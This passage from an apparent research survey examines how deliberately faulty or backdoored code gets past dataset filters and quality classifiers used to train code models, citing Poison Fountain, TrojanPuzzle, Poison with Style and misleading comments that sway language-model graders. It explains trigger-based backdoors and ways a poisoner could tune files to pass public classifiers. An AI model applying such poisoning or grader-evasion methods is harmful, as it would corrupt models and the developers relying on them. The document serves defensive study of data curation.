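Annotators for *StarCoder* (2023) looked through 50 to 100 files for each file extension to see whether they contained normal, human-written code. After this inspection, the team excluded 36 extensions and dropped the long-line rule for 27 others, since it did not suit every kind of file.

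A form rule can remove a larger share of good material than of bad. Zhang and colleagues ran text through the filters for FineWeb, a large dataset of web pages. These filters include a rule that most words must contain a letter. They kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written like technical documentation, but only 0.3% of real technical documentation.

Huang and colleagues test each filtering rule by looking at the files that only that rule would remove. They try different thresholds and discard the rule if these files aren't the kind they meant to exclude. They also use a language model to measure how predictable each file is in a sample of those that remain, and read the files at both extremes. Very predictable files may be too simple to teach a model anything, and very unpredictable ones may contain no pattern to learn. Poisoned code that looks like ordinary code would probably fall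 between these extremes and go unread.

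## Defective code written by language models, and a test of whether it is filtered out

Near-duplicate removal makes copying a poor way to get poisoned code into a dataset, so a poisoner needs many files that differ from one another. Language models have made such files easy to generate, along with the names and front pages that make a repository look real. Filters may not remove these files. When Zhang and colleagues ran deliberately faulty code from a public service through StarCoder2's filters, 93.6% of the files passed, almost the same share as for ordinary code from GitHub.

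### Cheaper fake projects

Writing enough original code to fill several repositories used to take a programmer a long time. A language model can now do it for a few dollars. In the earlier example, a poisoner had to publish 2,500 files for 250 of them to reach the training set. If each file takes about 1,500 tokens, the total is 3.75 million tokens, which would cost $3.75 at an assumed price of one dollar per million.

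The documented examples come from malware campaigns, and the AI-written part is usually the README. Trend Micro's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* describes fake projects that offered game cheats, cracked software and cryptocurrency tools. Their READMEs had too many emoji, unnatural phrasing and a very regular structure, so the researchers concluded that the operators had relied heavily on AI. The repositories contained no other files, and the README links led to malware in GitHub's Releases section.

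In 2026, the security company Netskope reported a campaign it calls TroyDen's Lure Factory, after a name its apparent operator uses on Telegram. Netskope connects the campaign to more than 300 malware packages disguised as developer tools, phone trackers, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots. The code in all the packages Netskope examined was hidden in the same way.

One of the repositories offered an easy way to install OpenClaw, a real AI project. It had a polished README, a companion website and installation commands that worked. Another developer, whose own project had 568 stars, had contributed functional code, possibly in good faith. The owner added the malware 15 days after the last ordinary commit and described the change as a README update in the commit message. Throwaway accounts supplied stars and forks. A dataset builder who collected this repository would have found real code,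 a real contributor and signs of popularity.

Netskope infers from the folder names that the operators used AI. The names included Diatrymiformes, an order of extinct birds, and nephrosclerosis, a kidney disease. Dozens of other samples followed the same pattern. Netskope argues that a person naming folders by hand would not choose such words. But a simple script could also pick them at random from a large dictionary, so the names are better evidence of automation than of a language model.

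Attackers also still copy real projects. Netskope's *Developers in the Crosshairs* (August 2026) found that the same campaign cloned well-known repositories of AI resources and changed their download links. A copy of a trusted project may work better than an invented one for an attacker who only wants visitors to click a link.

### Poison Fountain

None of these operators is known to have published large amounts of AI-written source code to influence a model. Poison Fountain, the service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to crawlers (programs that collect web pages), comes closer to doing this.

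On the project's website, the people behind it call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Futurism, which covered the launch in January 2026. An unnamed member told another news site that the people involved work for major US AI companies, but nobody appears to have confirmed this. The same person described the output as code with logic errors and other bugs that can damage a model trained on it.

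The project seems to depend heavily on one developer, who wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author in its Reddit community. Between February and June 2026, this developer announced 11 new versions of the generator. A separate tool packages such code as GitHub repositories.

It is unclear whether a language model writes the output. Zhang and colleagues found that the material repeated across responses was clean text and code that the service reuses from its sources, such as licence notices and the names of real functions. The service may therefore alter existing files instead of writing new ones, or do both.

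Even people interested in such tools disagreed about whether the output would get past filters, and nobody had measured whether it did. The researchers found 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about these tools. In 11 of them people asserted that the output would pass, and in 16 they expected filters to remove it.

### How much of the code was defective

Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. They classified 1,003 as code and 968 as text, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable.

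They then drew a random sample of 164 code files and 158 text documents. Three members of the team read all of them and looked for four kinds of defect:

- a call to an API that does not exist (an API is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs);
- incorrect use of a real API;
- a false factual claim;
- broken logic.

A document counted as defective if at least two of the three readers said so. By that standard, 109 of the 164 code files (66.5%) and 110 of the 158 text documents (69.6%) were defective. The readers found misuse of a real API in 57.9% of the code files and broken logic in 56.7%, so at least 48% had both.

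One example is a short piece of Swift code that saves a record. It should write a value if there is one and leave a blank if there isn't, but the faulty version does the reverse. Every function it calls exists and the file parses, so a reader has to follow the logic to notice the mistake.

The readers agreed closely. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

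κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The three readers reached 0.92, using a version of the measure for more than two people.

The defect rate for code was 66.5% in a sample of 164 files, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 59% to 74%. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the researchers did not audit ordinary code in the same way. Real projects contain bugs too, and three careful readers would find some of them. The audit shows that most of the service's code was bad, but not how much worse it was than the other code in a dataset. To measure the difference, the readers would have had to judge a mixture of both without knowing where each file came from.

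### Survival in StarCoder2's pipeline

For comparison, the researchers took 2,000 unfiltered source files from 104 GitHub repositories in eight programming languages. They chose repositories with 5 to 500 stars so that popular projects would not dominate. They also took 2,000 files from The Stack, which BigCode had already filtered. They ran all three sets through a reproduction of StarCoder2's pipeline.

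| Code | Files | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 1,003 | 93.6% |
| Raw GitHub | 2,000 | 95.0% |
| The Stack | 2,000 | 95.3% |

Poison Fountain's code survived 1.4 percentage points less often than the raw GitHub code. If every file were an independent draw, the standard error of that gap would be

√(0.936 × 0.064 / 1,003 + 0.950 × 0.050 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0091,

or 0.91 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 ± 1.96 × 0.91, which runs from about −0.4 to 3.2 points. The filters may therefore remove slightly more of the faulty code than of the real code, or they may not distinguish between them at all.

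The true interval is wider, because files from the same repository tend to be similar and the 2,000 GitHub files came from only 104 repositories, about 19 from each. If the correlation between files in the same repository were 0.1, a figure invented for illustration, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 3.6 points.

Even if the true value were at the top of the simple interval, filtering would help a builder little. If one file in every 1,000 is poisoned before filtering, and the pipeline keeps 95.0% of ordinary files and 91.8% of poisoned ones, about 0.97 files in every 1,000 are poisoned afterwards.

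The result is consistent with StarCoder2's rules, which measure a file's form. Almost all the Poison Fountain files (99.7%) were syntactically valid. The share of audited files that were defective was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% after.

Some simple checks that StarCoder2 does not use would have done no better. Imports that the researchers could not match to a known package appeared in 3.0% of the Poison Fountain files and 10.0% of the files from The Stack, so rejecting files for unresolved imports would remove a larger share of the real code. Among Python files that used the standard library, 3.4% of the Poison Fountain files and 3.8% of the real ones referred to something the library does not contain.

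The test is a poor measure of deduplication's effect, since a sample of 2,000 files has few of the copies that a full download of GitHub would contain. A full pipeline would remove far more ordinary files at that step. If near-duplicate removal cut 40% of the ordinary files, roughly as it did in *UltraData-Code*, and none of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share of the dataset would be about 1.6 times as high as before filtering. On the other hand, if Poison Fountain makes small changes to real files, a full pipeline might match them with the originals and keep only one version of each. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to compare Poison Fountain's output with a complete dataset.

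### Files from an attack known to work

Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain's code damages a model. A filter might let harmless mistakes through but still catch files that can change a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested this with files from published attacks, including TrojanPuzzle, which Aghakhani and colleagues had already shown to affect code models.

They used three variants of the TrojanPuzzle attack, with 60 poisoned files for each, and paired every poisoned file with its clean original. This comparison is better controlled than the one with GitHub code because the two files in a pair differ only in what the attacker added. In the pipeline test, the poisoned files survived at the same rate as the clean ones or up to 3.3 percentage points lower, a difference of two files in a set of 60.

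The Gopher rules, which Google DeepMind's researchers designed for ordinary text, check things such as a document's length and its share of symbols. They even accepted the poisoned TrojanPuzzle files 8.3 to 10.0 percentage points more often than the clean ones, because the added material made short files longer.

With only 60 pairs per variant, the test could easily miss a difference of a few points, but it does show that these filters don't remove most of the poisoned files while keeping the originals. Two attacks on text gave similar results. One plants a trigger word in film reviews, and the other trains a chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Across all three attacks, no pipeline or sequence of filters separated the poisoned and clean versions by more than 6.4 points.

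### Why the text fared worse

Far less of Poison Fountain's text survived filtering. The researchers reproduced three web-text filtering pipelines. FineWeb and C4 use only rules, while DCLM-baseline also uses a learned quality classifier as its last step. The raw web pages in the table come from Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies all three pipelines.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
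|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw web pages that passed the language check | 33.2% | 46.8% | Not reported |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The FineWeb and C4 pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of the raw web, but they keep only English, and most of the raw pages were in other languages. Among raw pages that passed the language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2%, compared with 13.0% for Poison Fountain. C4's kept 46.8%, slightly less than it did for Poison Fountain.

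The low rates do not show that the pipelines detect errors, because one Gopher rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. The rule also removes real technical documentation. In a sample of 50 text documents from the service, 41 were written as documentation, and FineWeb's pipeline kept only 1.6% of the text in that style. It must have kept most of the other text for the overall rate to reach 13.0%. An operator who switched to ordinary prose would probably get much more text through the filters.

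The researchers also checked whether FineWeb's pipeline had kept the better documents. Of the 27 audited documents it kept, 23 (85.2%) were defective, compared with 69.6% before filtering. With so few documents, the rise could be due to chance.

DCLM-baseline's pipeline rejected nearly everything, including 98.8% of the pages already in FineWeb. It kept 0.1% of Poison Fountain, or about one document out of 968. When the researchers ran the pipeline's learned classifier on its own, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of the English pages from the raw crawl. The full pipeline's far lower survival rate is therefore due in large part to the rules that run before the classifier.

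Another classifier, FineWeb-Edu, which scores how educational a page is, gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21 and FineWeb's pages 1.14. The difference is small, but a builder who hopes to remove the errors would need Poison Fountain's text to score lower. Text written like documentation may look educational whether or not it is true. Both classifiers scored text, and StarCoder2's pipeline has no learned classifier, so the study does not show how a classifier trained on code would score the faulty programs.

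Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, did not help either. Some dataset builders discard text with high perplexity, but Poison Fountain's text had a median of 31, against 42 for FineWeb, so such a filter would be more likely to keep the faulty text.

An experiment with nonsense text shows how much filtering can depend on formatting. Some website owners use a crawler tarpit, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time rather than to poison a model. The researchers rebuilt the page format of one tarpit and filled the pages with text from a simple generator that strings words together by how often they follow one another. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop and 16.4% when it did not, although the text was equally meaningless in both cases.

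### Language models as auditors

Three people cannot read millions of files, so the researchers tested whether language models could do the audit. They gave six models the same definitions and examples the human readers had used and asked them about each kind of defect in the 322 documents.

The best of them, Kimi-K2, reached a kappa of 0.57 with the human verdicts, and the worst, GLM-4-32B, reached 0.16. The formula above shows why the best score is less impressive than the raw agreement of 80% suggests. People called 68.0% of the documents defective and Kimi-K2 called 59.6% defective. Two judges who gave those verdicts at random would agree on

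0.680 × 0.596 + 0.320 × 0.404 ≈ 0.535

of the documents. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) ≈ 0.57.

These figures also imply that Kimi-K2 flagged about 79% of the documents that people considered defective, and about 18% of those they considered sound. As a filter, it would remove far more of Poison Fountain's errors than StarCoder2's rules would. But it would be expensive to run on every file in a large dataset, and if it wrongly flagged ordinary code at the same rate, the builder would lose nearly a fifth of the good files.

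Looking only at the totals could mislead a builder. GPT-5.4-mini called 64.6% of the documents defective, close to the human figure, but its kappa was only 0.48 because it often chose different documents. The models agreed most with the human readers on nonexistent functions and false facts, which they could often check from a single line. They missed more of the broken logic and incorrect uses of real functions, where a reader has to understand the whole document.

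This is weak evidence about what language models can do in general. None of the six models was among the strongest available when the study came out, and each used one fixed prompt and could not run the code. A stronger model with time to test a program might do much better.

### From the test to a real dataset

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, which reports these results, measures only part of the process by which poisoned code gets into a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) proposes a framework for poisoned web pages with three steps, each with its own probability. Someone has to place the text, a crawler has to preserve it, and it has to get through curation. Zhang and colleagues tested the curation step for code. They assumed that somebody would upload Poison Fountain's code to public repositories and that a builder would collect it. They estimated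 *s*, the survival rate in the first section's arithmetic, but not how many files anyone has published or how many a builder would collect.

The researchers found little outside the laboratory. In six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed, all from the developer's own site. Ten were code, and all ten passed StarCoder2's filters, although with so few files the true pass rate could be as low as 72%. The researchers also looked for an independent deployment of the service that someone had mentioned on Reddit, but found no record of it in Common Crawl.

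The researchers searched two crawls' worth of FineWeb, a released training dataset, and found one page from a tool of this general kind among more than 443 million documents. The page was nonsense from a tarpit called Nepenthes. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls, so the 3.0% survival rate for archived pages from that site predicts about one survivor. This supports the reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, at least for that kind of page. The researchers had no similar check for code.

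They also did not train a model on any of the output, so its effect is unknown. The experiment by Souly and colleagues is a poor guide here, because its 250 documents all trained the model to give one response to one trigger, whereas each defect that the human readers confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. Training on those responses would expose a model to hundreds of unrelated mistakes. These may act more like noise than like a backdoor, in which case dilution with good code could help more than it did against the backdoor.

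A poisoner with a specific goal would do the opposite and repeat one flaw in many different programs. The survival rates suggest that StarCoder2's filters would not stop that either, as long as the programs differed enough to survive deduplication.

The study did not test any company's private pipeline. Commercial developers may run the code, check it with stronger models or exclude unknown publishers. StarCoder2's filters date from 2024, but they are still relevant to open datasets such as The Stack v3, which uses nearly the same rules.

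A builder has few ways to check whether a dataset already contains this material. The researchers tried to find strings that would identify Poison Fountain's output elsewhere, but the errors were unique to each response, so searching for a known error would find only the original document. The strings that did recur also appear in real code. The researchers then tried to flag invented function and variable names by comparing them with a list from half of their sample of The Stack, but this flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half. They had to rely on Common Crawl's record of which site had supplied each page, which a builder cannot do for code without a similar record.

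## What learned quality classifiers reward and miss

Fixed rules can't determine whether a file is worth learning from, so many dataset builders add a quality classifier. The published ones mostly reward code that is clear, tidy and useful for teaching. Poisoned code can be all of these, and none of the published grading prompts mentions security. A strict classifier could therefore raise the share of poisoned code in a dataset, though nobody appears to have tested this on code.

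### How builders make a classifier

A large language model can read a file and grade it, but running one on hundreds of billions of tokens would cost too much. Builders get around this in four steps:

1. They draw a sample of files.
2. A strong model grades each file according to a written prompt.
3. They train a much smaller model to predict the grades.
4. The small model scores the whole dataset, and the builders drop files that score below a cutoff.

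Microsoft's small code model phi-1 is an early example of filtering training data with a learned classifier. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with more than 35 million Python files and Stack Overflow samples. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 of them, and a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, learned to predict the grades. The filter kept about 6 billion of 35 billion tokens. A 350-million-parameter model solved 12.19% of the HumanEval problems after training on the unfiltered data, and 17.68% after training on the filtered data for less than half as long.

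In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 15 languages from StarCoder2's training data and called the result Stack-Edu. Llama 3 70B graded the samples from 0 to 5, and each language got its own classifier. The team compared cutoffs by training models on the filtered code. A cutoff of 3 worked well for most languages, but 2 worked better for Java. They also tried HTML, but the classifier did so poorly that they kept the unfiltered files.

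ByteDance used a milder filter that dropped only the lowest-scoring 10% or so of files. According to *Seed-Coder* (2025), DeepSeek-V2-Chat graded 222,066 files from 0 to 10, and ByteDance trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict those scores.

The Chinese retailer JD.com used a similar method for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026). A code model graded each sample ten times, and the developers used the lowest score to train a smaller model. They treated scores from 2.5 to 6 as medium quality and scores above 6 as high quality.

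| Classifier | What the grader looks for | Files graded | Cutoff | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | Value to a student learning the basics | About 100,000 | Not given | HumanEval: 12.19% → 17.68% |
| Stack-Edu | Teaching value | 500,000 per language | 3 out of 5, or 2 for Java | Python: 20.7% → 25.6%; C++: 16.7% → 24.8% |
| Seed-Coder | Readability, modularity, clarity and reusability | 222,066 | Lowest 10% or so dropped | Higher benchmark scores, shown only as a graph |
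| JoyAI-LLM Flash | Not listed | Not given | 2.5 for medium, 6 for high | None given with the description of the scorer |

These are real improvements, but the phi-1 and Stack-Edu figures come from HumanEval and its translations into other languages. The graders give high scores to the kind of short, self-contained code that these tests require. The benchmark results do not show whether the resulting models write safer programs.

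Other developers reuse Stack-Edu's classifiers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers used them to score code, then sampled from the top 20% of score groups in each language, weighting some groups more heavily. A poisoned file that scores well could therefore get into more than one model's training data.

### What the grading prompts ask for

Stack-Edu's prompt scores a Python program by adding up points. The program gets one point for being valid code, another for dealing with practical concepts, and a third if it is suitable for teaching, well structured and has some comments. The fourth point is for self-contained programs that resemble a school exercise or tutorial, and the fifth is for outstanding lessons with step-by-step explanations.

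The prompt's criteria don't cover whether the program is correct or safe to use, so a short, well-explained program that stores passwords insecurely could meet all of them. Llama 3 might still give it a lower score, since a lesson that teaches an obvious mistake has little educational value.

Seed-Coder's prompt addresses correctness under reusability, where it lists the absence of syntax or logical errors alongside avoiding hard-coded data, providing complete functionality and making functions easy to reuse. The other three headings cover matters such as comments, naming, formatting, short functions and repeated code, and the prompt does not mention security.

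The prompt also sets a score of zero for data files, automatically generated code, and code with almost no logic. This rule could catch some files from the malware campaigns, such as those that are mostly encoded text. It would be less useful against a working program with one bad setting.

*Seed-Coder* includes an example of tidy code that is wrong. A Python function meant to print a description of the temperature has a detailed explanation and a neat series of conditions, but it prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below zero and above one, which is impossible. The paper uses the function to show how easily people overlook such errors, but does not give the function's score.

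Good structure is a poor guide to correctness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a study of C# tasks in which structure and correctness had a correlation of only 0.075. If the relationship is linear, structure accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in correctness (0.075²). Rewarding structure alone can also backfire. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), another review, describes a training method that produced trivial programs that did not work when it rewarded a model only for quality.

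### Where the grades go wrong

A grader may not recognise correct code even when the prompt asks for it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 2,000 solutions to programming problems, half of them wrong, and asked which were correct. The researchers then changed comments, variable names and other details that did not affect what the programs did, and asked again.

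Every model was easy to sway. Adding a comment that claimed the code was correct lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect Python programs from 63.1% to 51.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 80.7% to 65.3%. Adding unused functions also changed some verdicts. Telling the models to write test cases before judging did not solve the problem.

Those models are old by December 2026 standards, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the graders behind Stack-Edu and Seed-Coder are equally old, and builders still use the Stack-Edu classifiers. The models also had a description of what each program was supposed to do. A grader of GitHub files has to work that out from the code and its comments, which probably makes errors harder to spot.

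Graders can also be unreliable about readability. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that language models' readability scores had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings for Java and 0.02 for Python. ByteDance had to adjust for a related problem when it graded web pages about code. Shops and documentation sites got high scores because of their standard formatting, while forums got low scores despite their valuable content.

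The small model adds errors of its own. Seed-Coder's scorer was off by an average of 0.91 points on 1,178 test files. When the developers gave each of the 11 possible grades equal weight, so that common grades did not dominate, the average error was 1.37 points.

Stack-Edu's developers instead report an F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of accepted files that the grader would also have accepted, with recall *R*, the share of the grader's choices that the classifier finds:

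*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Most of the classifiers scored above 0.7. If precision and recall were both exactly 0.7, the large model would have rejected three in ten of the accepted files had it graded them directly.

Errors of this kind could matter more for poisoned code than for ordinary code. DeepSeek-V2-Chat explained each of its grades, but ByteDance used only the scores to train the small model. If the large model deducted a point for a reversed condition, the small model's training data showed only the file and a slightly lower score. The small model can learn from many examples that comments raise the score, but a rare logical error is much harder to learn this way.

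### When a filter makes the problem worse

A quality classifier can remove most of the poisoned files and still leave the dataset with a higher proportion of them. To see why, compare the survival rate of poisoned code, *s*ₚ, with that of ordinary code, *s*ₒ. Their ratio is the enrichment:

enrichment = *s*ₚ / *s*ₒ.

An enrichment of 1 means that the filter treats both kinds of code alike. If the enrichment is below 1, the filter reduces the poison's share of the data, and if it is above 1, the filter increases that share.

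Suppose a dataset of 10 million files contains 1,000 poisoned ones, or 0.01%. The classifier keeps 40% of the poisoned files because they are tidy and well explained, but only 10% of the rest. That leaves 400 poisoned files among about 1 million, or 0.04%. The poison's share has grown about fourfold because the enrichment is 40% / 10% = 4.

The number of poisoned files has still fallen from 1,000 to 400, which may help the builder, since the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Whether it helps depends on how much training the builder does with the remaining data. If the builder planned to train on each of the 10 million files once and keeps the same training budget, the model will train on each remaining file about ten times, and will therefore see poisoned files about 4,000 times instead of 1,000.

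In the first section's arithmetic, filtering has reduced *s* but increased *w*. With a fixed budget, the number of encounters with the poison changes by the same factor as the poison's share of the data. Builders often repeat heavily filtered data. Microsoft, for example, trained phi-1's base model for about eight passes over its data. It is unclear whether 400 files seen ten times have the same effect as 4,000 different files.

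A filter helps the poisoner most when every poisoned file survives, so the enrichment can't exceed 1/*s*ₒ. The table gives this limit for several filters, based on the share of tokens they kept.

| Filtered data | Share of tokens kept | Highest possible enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1, Python and Stack Overflow | About 17% | About 6 |
| Stack-Edu, C++ | 23% | 4.4 |
| Stack-Edu, JavaScript | 25% | 4.1 |
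| Stack-Edu, Python | 43% | 2.3 |
| Stack-Edu, Java | 92% | 1.1 |
| Seed-Coder, all files | About 90% | About 1.1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true values could be far lower, even below 1. But the bounds depend heavily on the cutoff. Seed-Coder's filter can hardly increase the poison's share, while the Stack-Edu filter could more than quadruple it for C++.

Selecting again from the highest scores raises the maximum possible increase in the poison's share. If Olmo 3's score groups were all the same size, keeping the top 20% of them could multiply that share by up to another five. For C++, the two steps together could multiply it by up to 4.4 × 5 = 22.

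### Evidence from manipulated text

The clearest success for a quality classifier comes from an experiment on ordinary text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for dataset owners to find out whether someone has trained a model on their data. The researchers planted altered text that would teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the data. An optimisation program chose the words for their expected effect on training, so the text did not have to make sense.

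The method worked on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, even though the altered text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The models' scores on standard tests did not change significantly. But a quality classifier from Nvidia's NeMo Curator rated every sample of the altered text as low quality. Removing everything with that rating would have eliminated all of the poison.

This is good evidence that a classifier can stop poison that looks like nonsense, but much weaker evidence that it can stop poison that reads well, because Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make theirs look natural. They also do not report how much ordinary text the classifier rated as low quality, so it is unclear how much would be removed along with the poison.

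The result may not apply to code either. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) tested several open classifiers for web text, including NeMo Curator's. These classifiers tended to miss documents about code, although their developers had trained them partly on such documents. Two of them kept less code than random selection would have. A filter like that might remove poisoned code only because it removes code in general.

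Other results for text are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues' scores from DCLM's classifier imply an enrichment of about 3.8 for Poison Fountain's faulty text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that replacing natural comments on web pages with hostile ones made no significant difference to whether the pages survived filtering, so the enrichment was close to 1. Those filters judged whole pages, and a comment may be too small a part of a page to affect its score.

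These results probably differ because of how the text looked. The optimised text looked wrong to a classifier, Poison Fountain's text resembled technical documentation, and the comments appeared on ordinary pages.

### Evidence from poisoned code

Poisoned code doesn't have to look odd, even though code must follow stricter rules than text. Several researchers have made poisoned code that is valid and does something useful. For *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) produced about 120,000 Python programs, some secure and others with one of five common kinds of vulnerability. They checked the programs automatically for syntax errors and undefined variables.

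In their scenario, an attacker uses such code to fine-tune an open code model, then publishes the altered model as a safe coding assistant. This is model poisoning, so the attacker does not have to get anything past a dataset builder. The altered model is supposed to write vulnerable code only when a trigger is present.

The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model, with a separate altered version for each kind of vulnerability. On test programs similar to the training data, the altered models wrote vulnerable code in 67.2% to 94.9% of cases with the trigger and in 3.2% to 25.3% without it. On randomly chosen real programs, the rate with the trigger ranged from 1.0% to 83.2%. The models also became somewhat worse at ordinary programming, with HumanEval scores falling from 85.4% to between 73.8% and 82.9%.

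In a test on a smaller model, further training on 8,000 secure programs did not reliably remove the behaviour. When the trigger was present, the model still wrote vulnerable code in 60.2% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the vulnerability.

These results show that poisoned code does not have to be messy or broken to change a model. Tran and colleagues did not test how such code would fare in a curation pipeline. Each version of the model was trained on 13,638 to 32,706 examples built for the attack. About half of them were poisoned, a far higher share than a public dataset is likely to contain.

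No published study appears to have run deliberately manipulated code through a quality classifier made for code. The claim that these classifiers favour poisoned code is therefore an inference from the results for text and the criteria in the grading prompts. The inference is reasonable for well-explained, self-contained programs, but the size of the effect is unknown. Stack-Edu's classifiers are public, so anyone with poisoned files and their clean originals could measure it.

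### Using several graders

Keeping only the files that several graders all accept is meant to keep poisoned files out, but it can increase their share of the kept data if the graders have the same preferences. Suppose two graders each accept 40% of poisoned files and 10% of ordinary ones, and their decisions are independent within each group. Both will accept 16% of the poisoned files but only 1% of the ordinary ones, so the enrichment, which is the ratio of the two acceptance rates, rises from 4 to 16.

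Real graders would agree more often than this, so the increase would be smaller. ByteDance compared three graders, GPT-4 Turbo and two DeepSeek models, and found their scores consistent except for some disagreements about which files deserved a zero. It took this as a sign that it could safely use the cheaper DeepSeek-V2-Chat. But consistent scores may also mean that all three miss the same faults.

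A second grader is more useful if it checks for something different from the first. If it checked for security problems and accepted 20% of the poisoned files and 80% of the ordinary ones, its enrichment would be 0.25. Again assuming independence, using both graders would bring the enrichment back to 4 × 0.25 = 1. Static analysis could serve the same purpose as the second grader.

Using graders from different model families may also help. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of language models as judges of code, lists favouritism towards code from the judge's own model family as a possible bias. A poisoner could exploit this by generating files with the same model that the builder uses for grading.

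Running one grader several times, as JD.com did, helps if the grader detects a fault only some of the time. If it detects a particular fault in one run out of five and marks the file down whenever it does, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs catches the fault is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. Taking the lowest score then ensures that the training label reflects any fault that was caught. But ten runs won't catch a fault that the grader never detects, and the small model trained on the labels still has to learn to recognise the faults they reflect.

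People can also check some of the files. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) describes scoring samples of the data for Ling-Coder-Lite, another code model, using rules, a language model and human reviewers. The builders send data back for more processing if its overall score is too low, for example below 85 out of 100. This works well for finding a bad batch, but it is unlikely to find a few poisoned files. If 250 of 10 million files are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one.

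### Hiding the cutoff and retraining

A builder can keep the cutoff secret so that a poisoner does not know what score a file needs. This makes the attack less certain, but mainly for files near the cutoff. A poisoner can instead aim for the highest score, and can easily guess that clear structure and helpful comments will raise it. Stack-Edu's prompt, cutoffs and classifiers are all public, so a poisoner could also test files against them before uploading. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from reproducing a filter to check it.

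A more lenient cutoff limits the possible enrichment even if the cutoff is public, but the builder keeps more poor code and may lose some of the gains that strict filtering brought to phi-1 and Stack-Edu.

In adversarial retraining, the builder collects or creates manipulated files, labels them as bad, and retrains the classifier to reject them. Some false alarms would be acceptable. If the classifier caught 80% of 250 poisoned files and wrongly rejected 100,000 of 10 million good ones, the builder would lose only about 1% of the dataset.

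Finding a pattern that the classifier can learn is harder. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes a way for code owners to discourage unauthorised training by adding poison that leaves their programs working. To test whether the poison could be filtered out, the researchers trained a detector on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned. They found no useful cutoff, because settings that caught more of the poison also flagged more clean code, until the detector flagged all the clean code. They conclude that this detector had not learned a reliable pattern, but not that detection is impossible.

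That test favoured the detector, which had plenty of labelled examples of the attack it was meant to detect. A real builder would usually have to guess what a future poisoner might do. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found a similar weakness in text, where classifiers trained on artificially manipulated passages struggled to detect insertions across varied topics and styles.

Some builders now rewrite code as well as filter it. *Bridging Generation and Training* reports that in SwallowCode, a Python dataset, rewriting raised scores on HumanEval-type benchmarks more than filtering by score did. Rewriting might remove comments or formatting that a poisoner relies on. But JD.com's rewriting model has to preserve the code's intended function, and it may preserve a hidden flaw too. JD.com then scores the rewritten code and keeps only files that score above 7, so a surviving flaw could sit in a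 tidier file with a better score than the original.

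## Better evidence than stars about a repository's origin

Well-written poisoned code can pass fixed rules and may score well with quality classifiers, so a dataset builder also needs to know who published a file and when. The public record contains better evidence of this than a star count. The evidence that is hardest to fake depends on someone the poisoner doesn't control, such as an established programmer who reviews a change. But most repositories don't have this evidence, and a builder who required it would discard a lot of good code.

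### What a builder can check

| Evidence | Cost to fake | Coverage | Good code that a strict rule would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age and activity | Waiting, or buying an old account | Every account | Newcomers' work |
| Issues and reviews from established contributors | Useful work over months, or a stolen account | Projects with outside contributors | Most personal projects |
| Dependent projects | Low if any dependent counts, high if only established ones do | Mainly libraries | Applications, scripts and exercises |
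| Package downloads | A short script | Published packages | Anything that is not a package |
| Signed commits | Nothing, with a new account | Authors who sign their work | Everyone else's work |
| Archived first-publication date | Waiting | Repositories that an archive has recorded | Recent code, until it is old enough |

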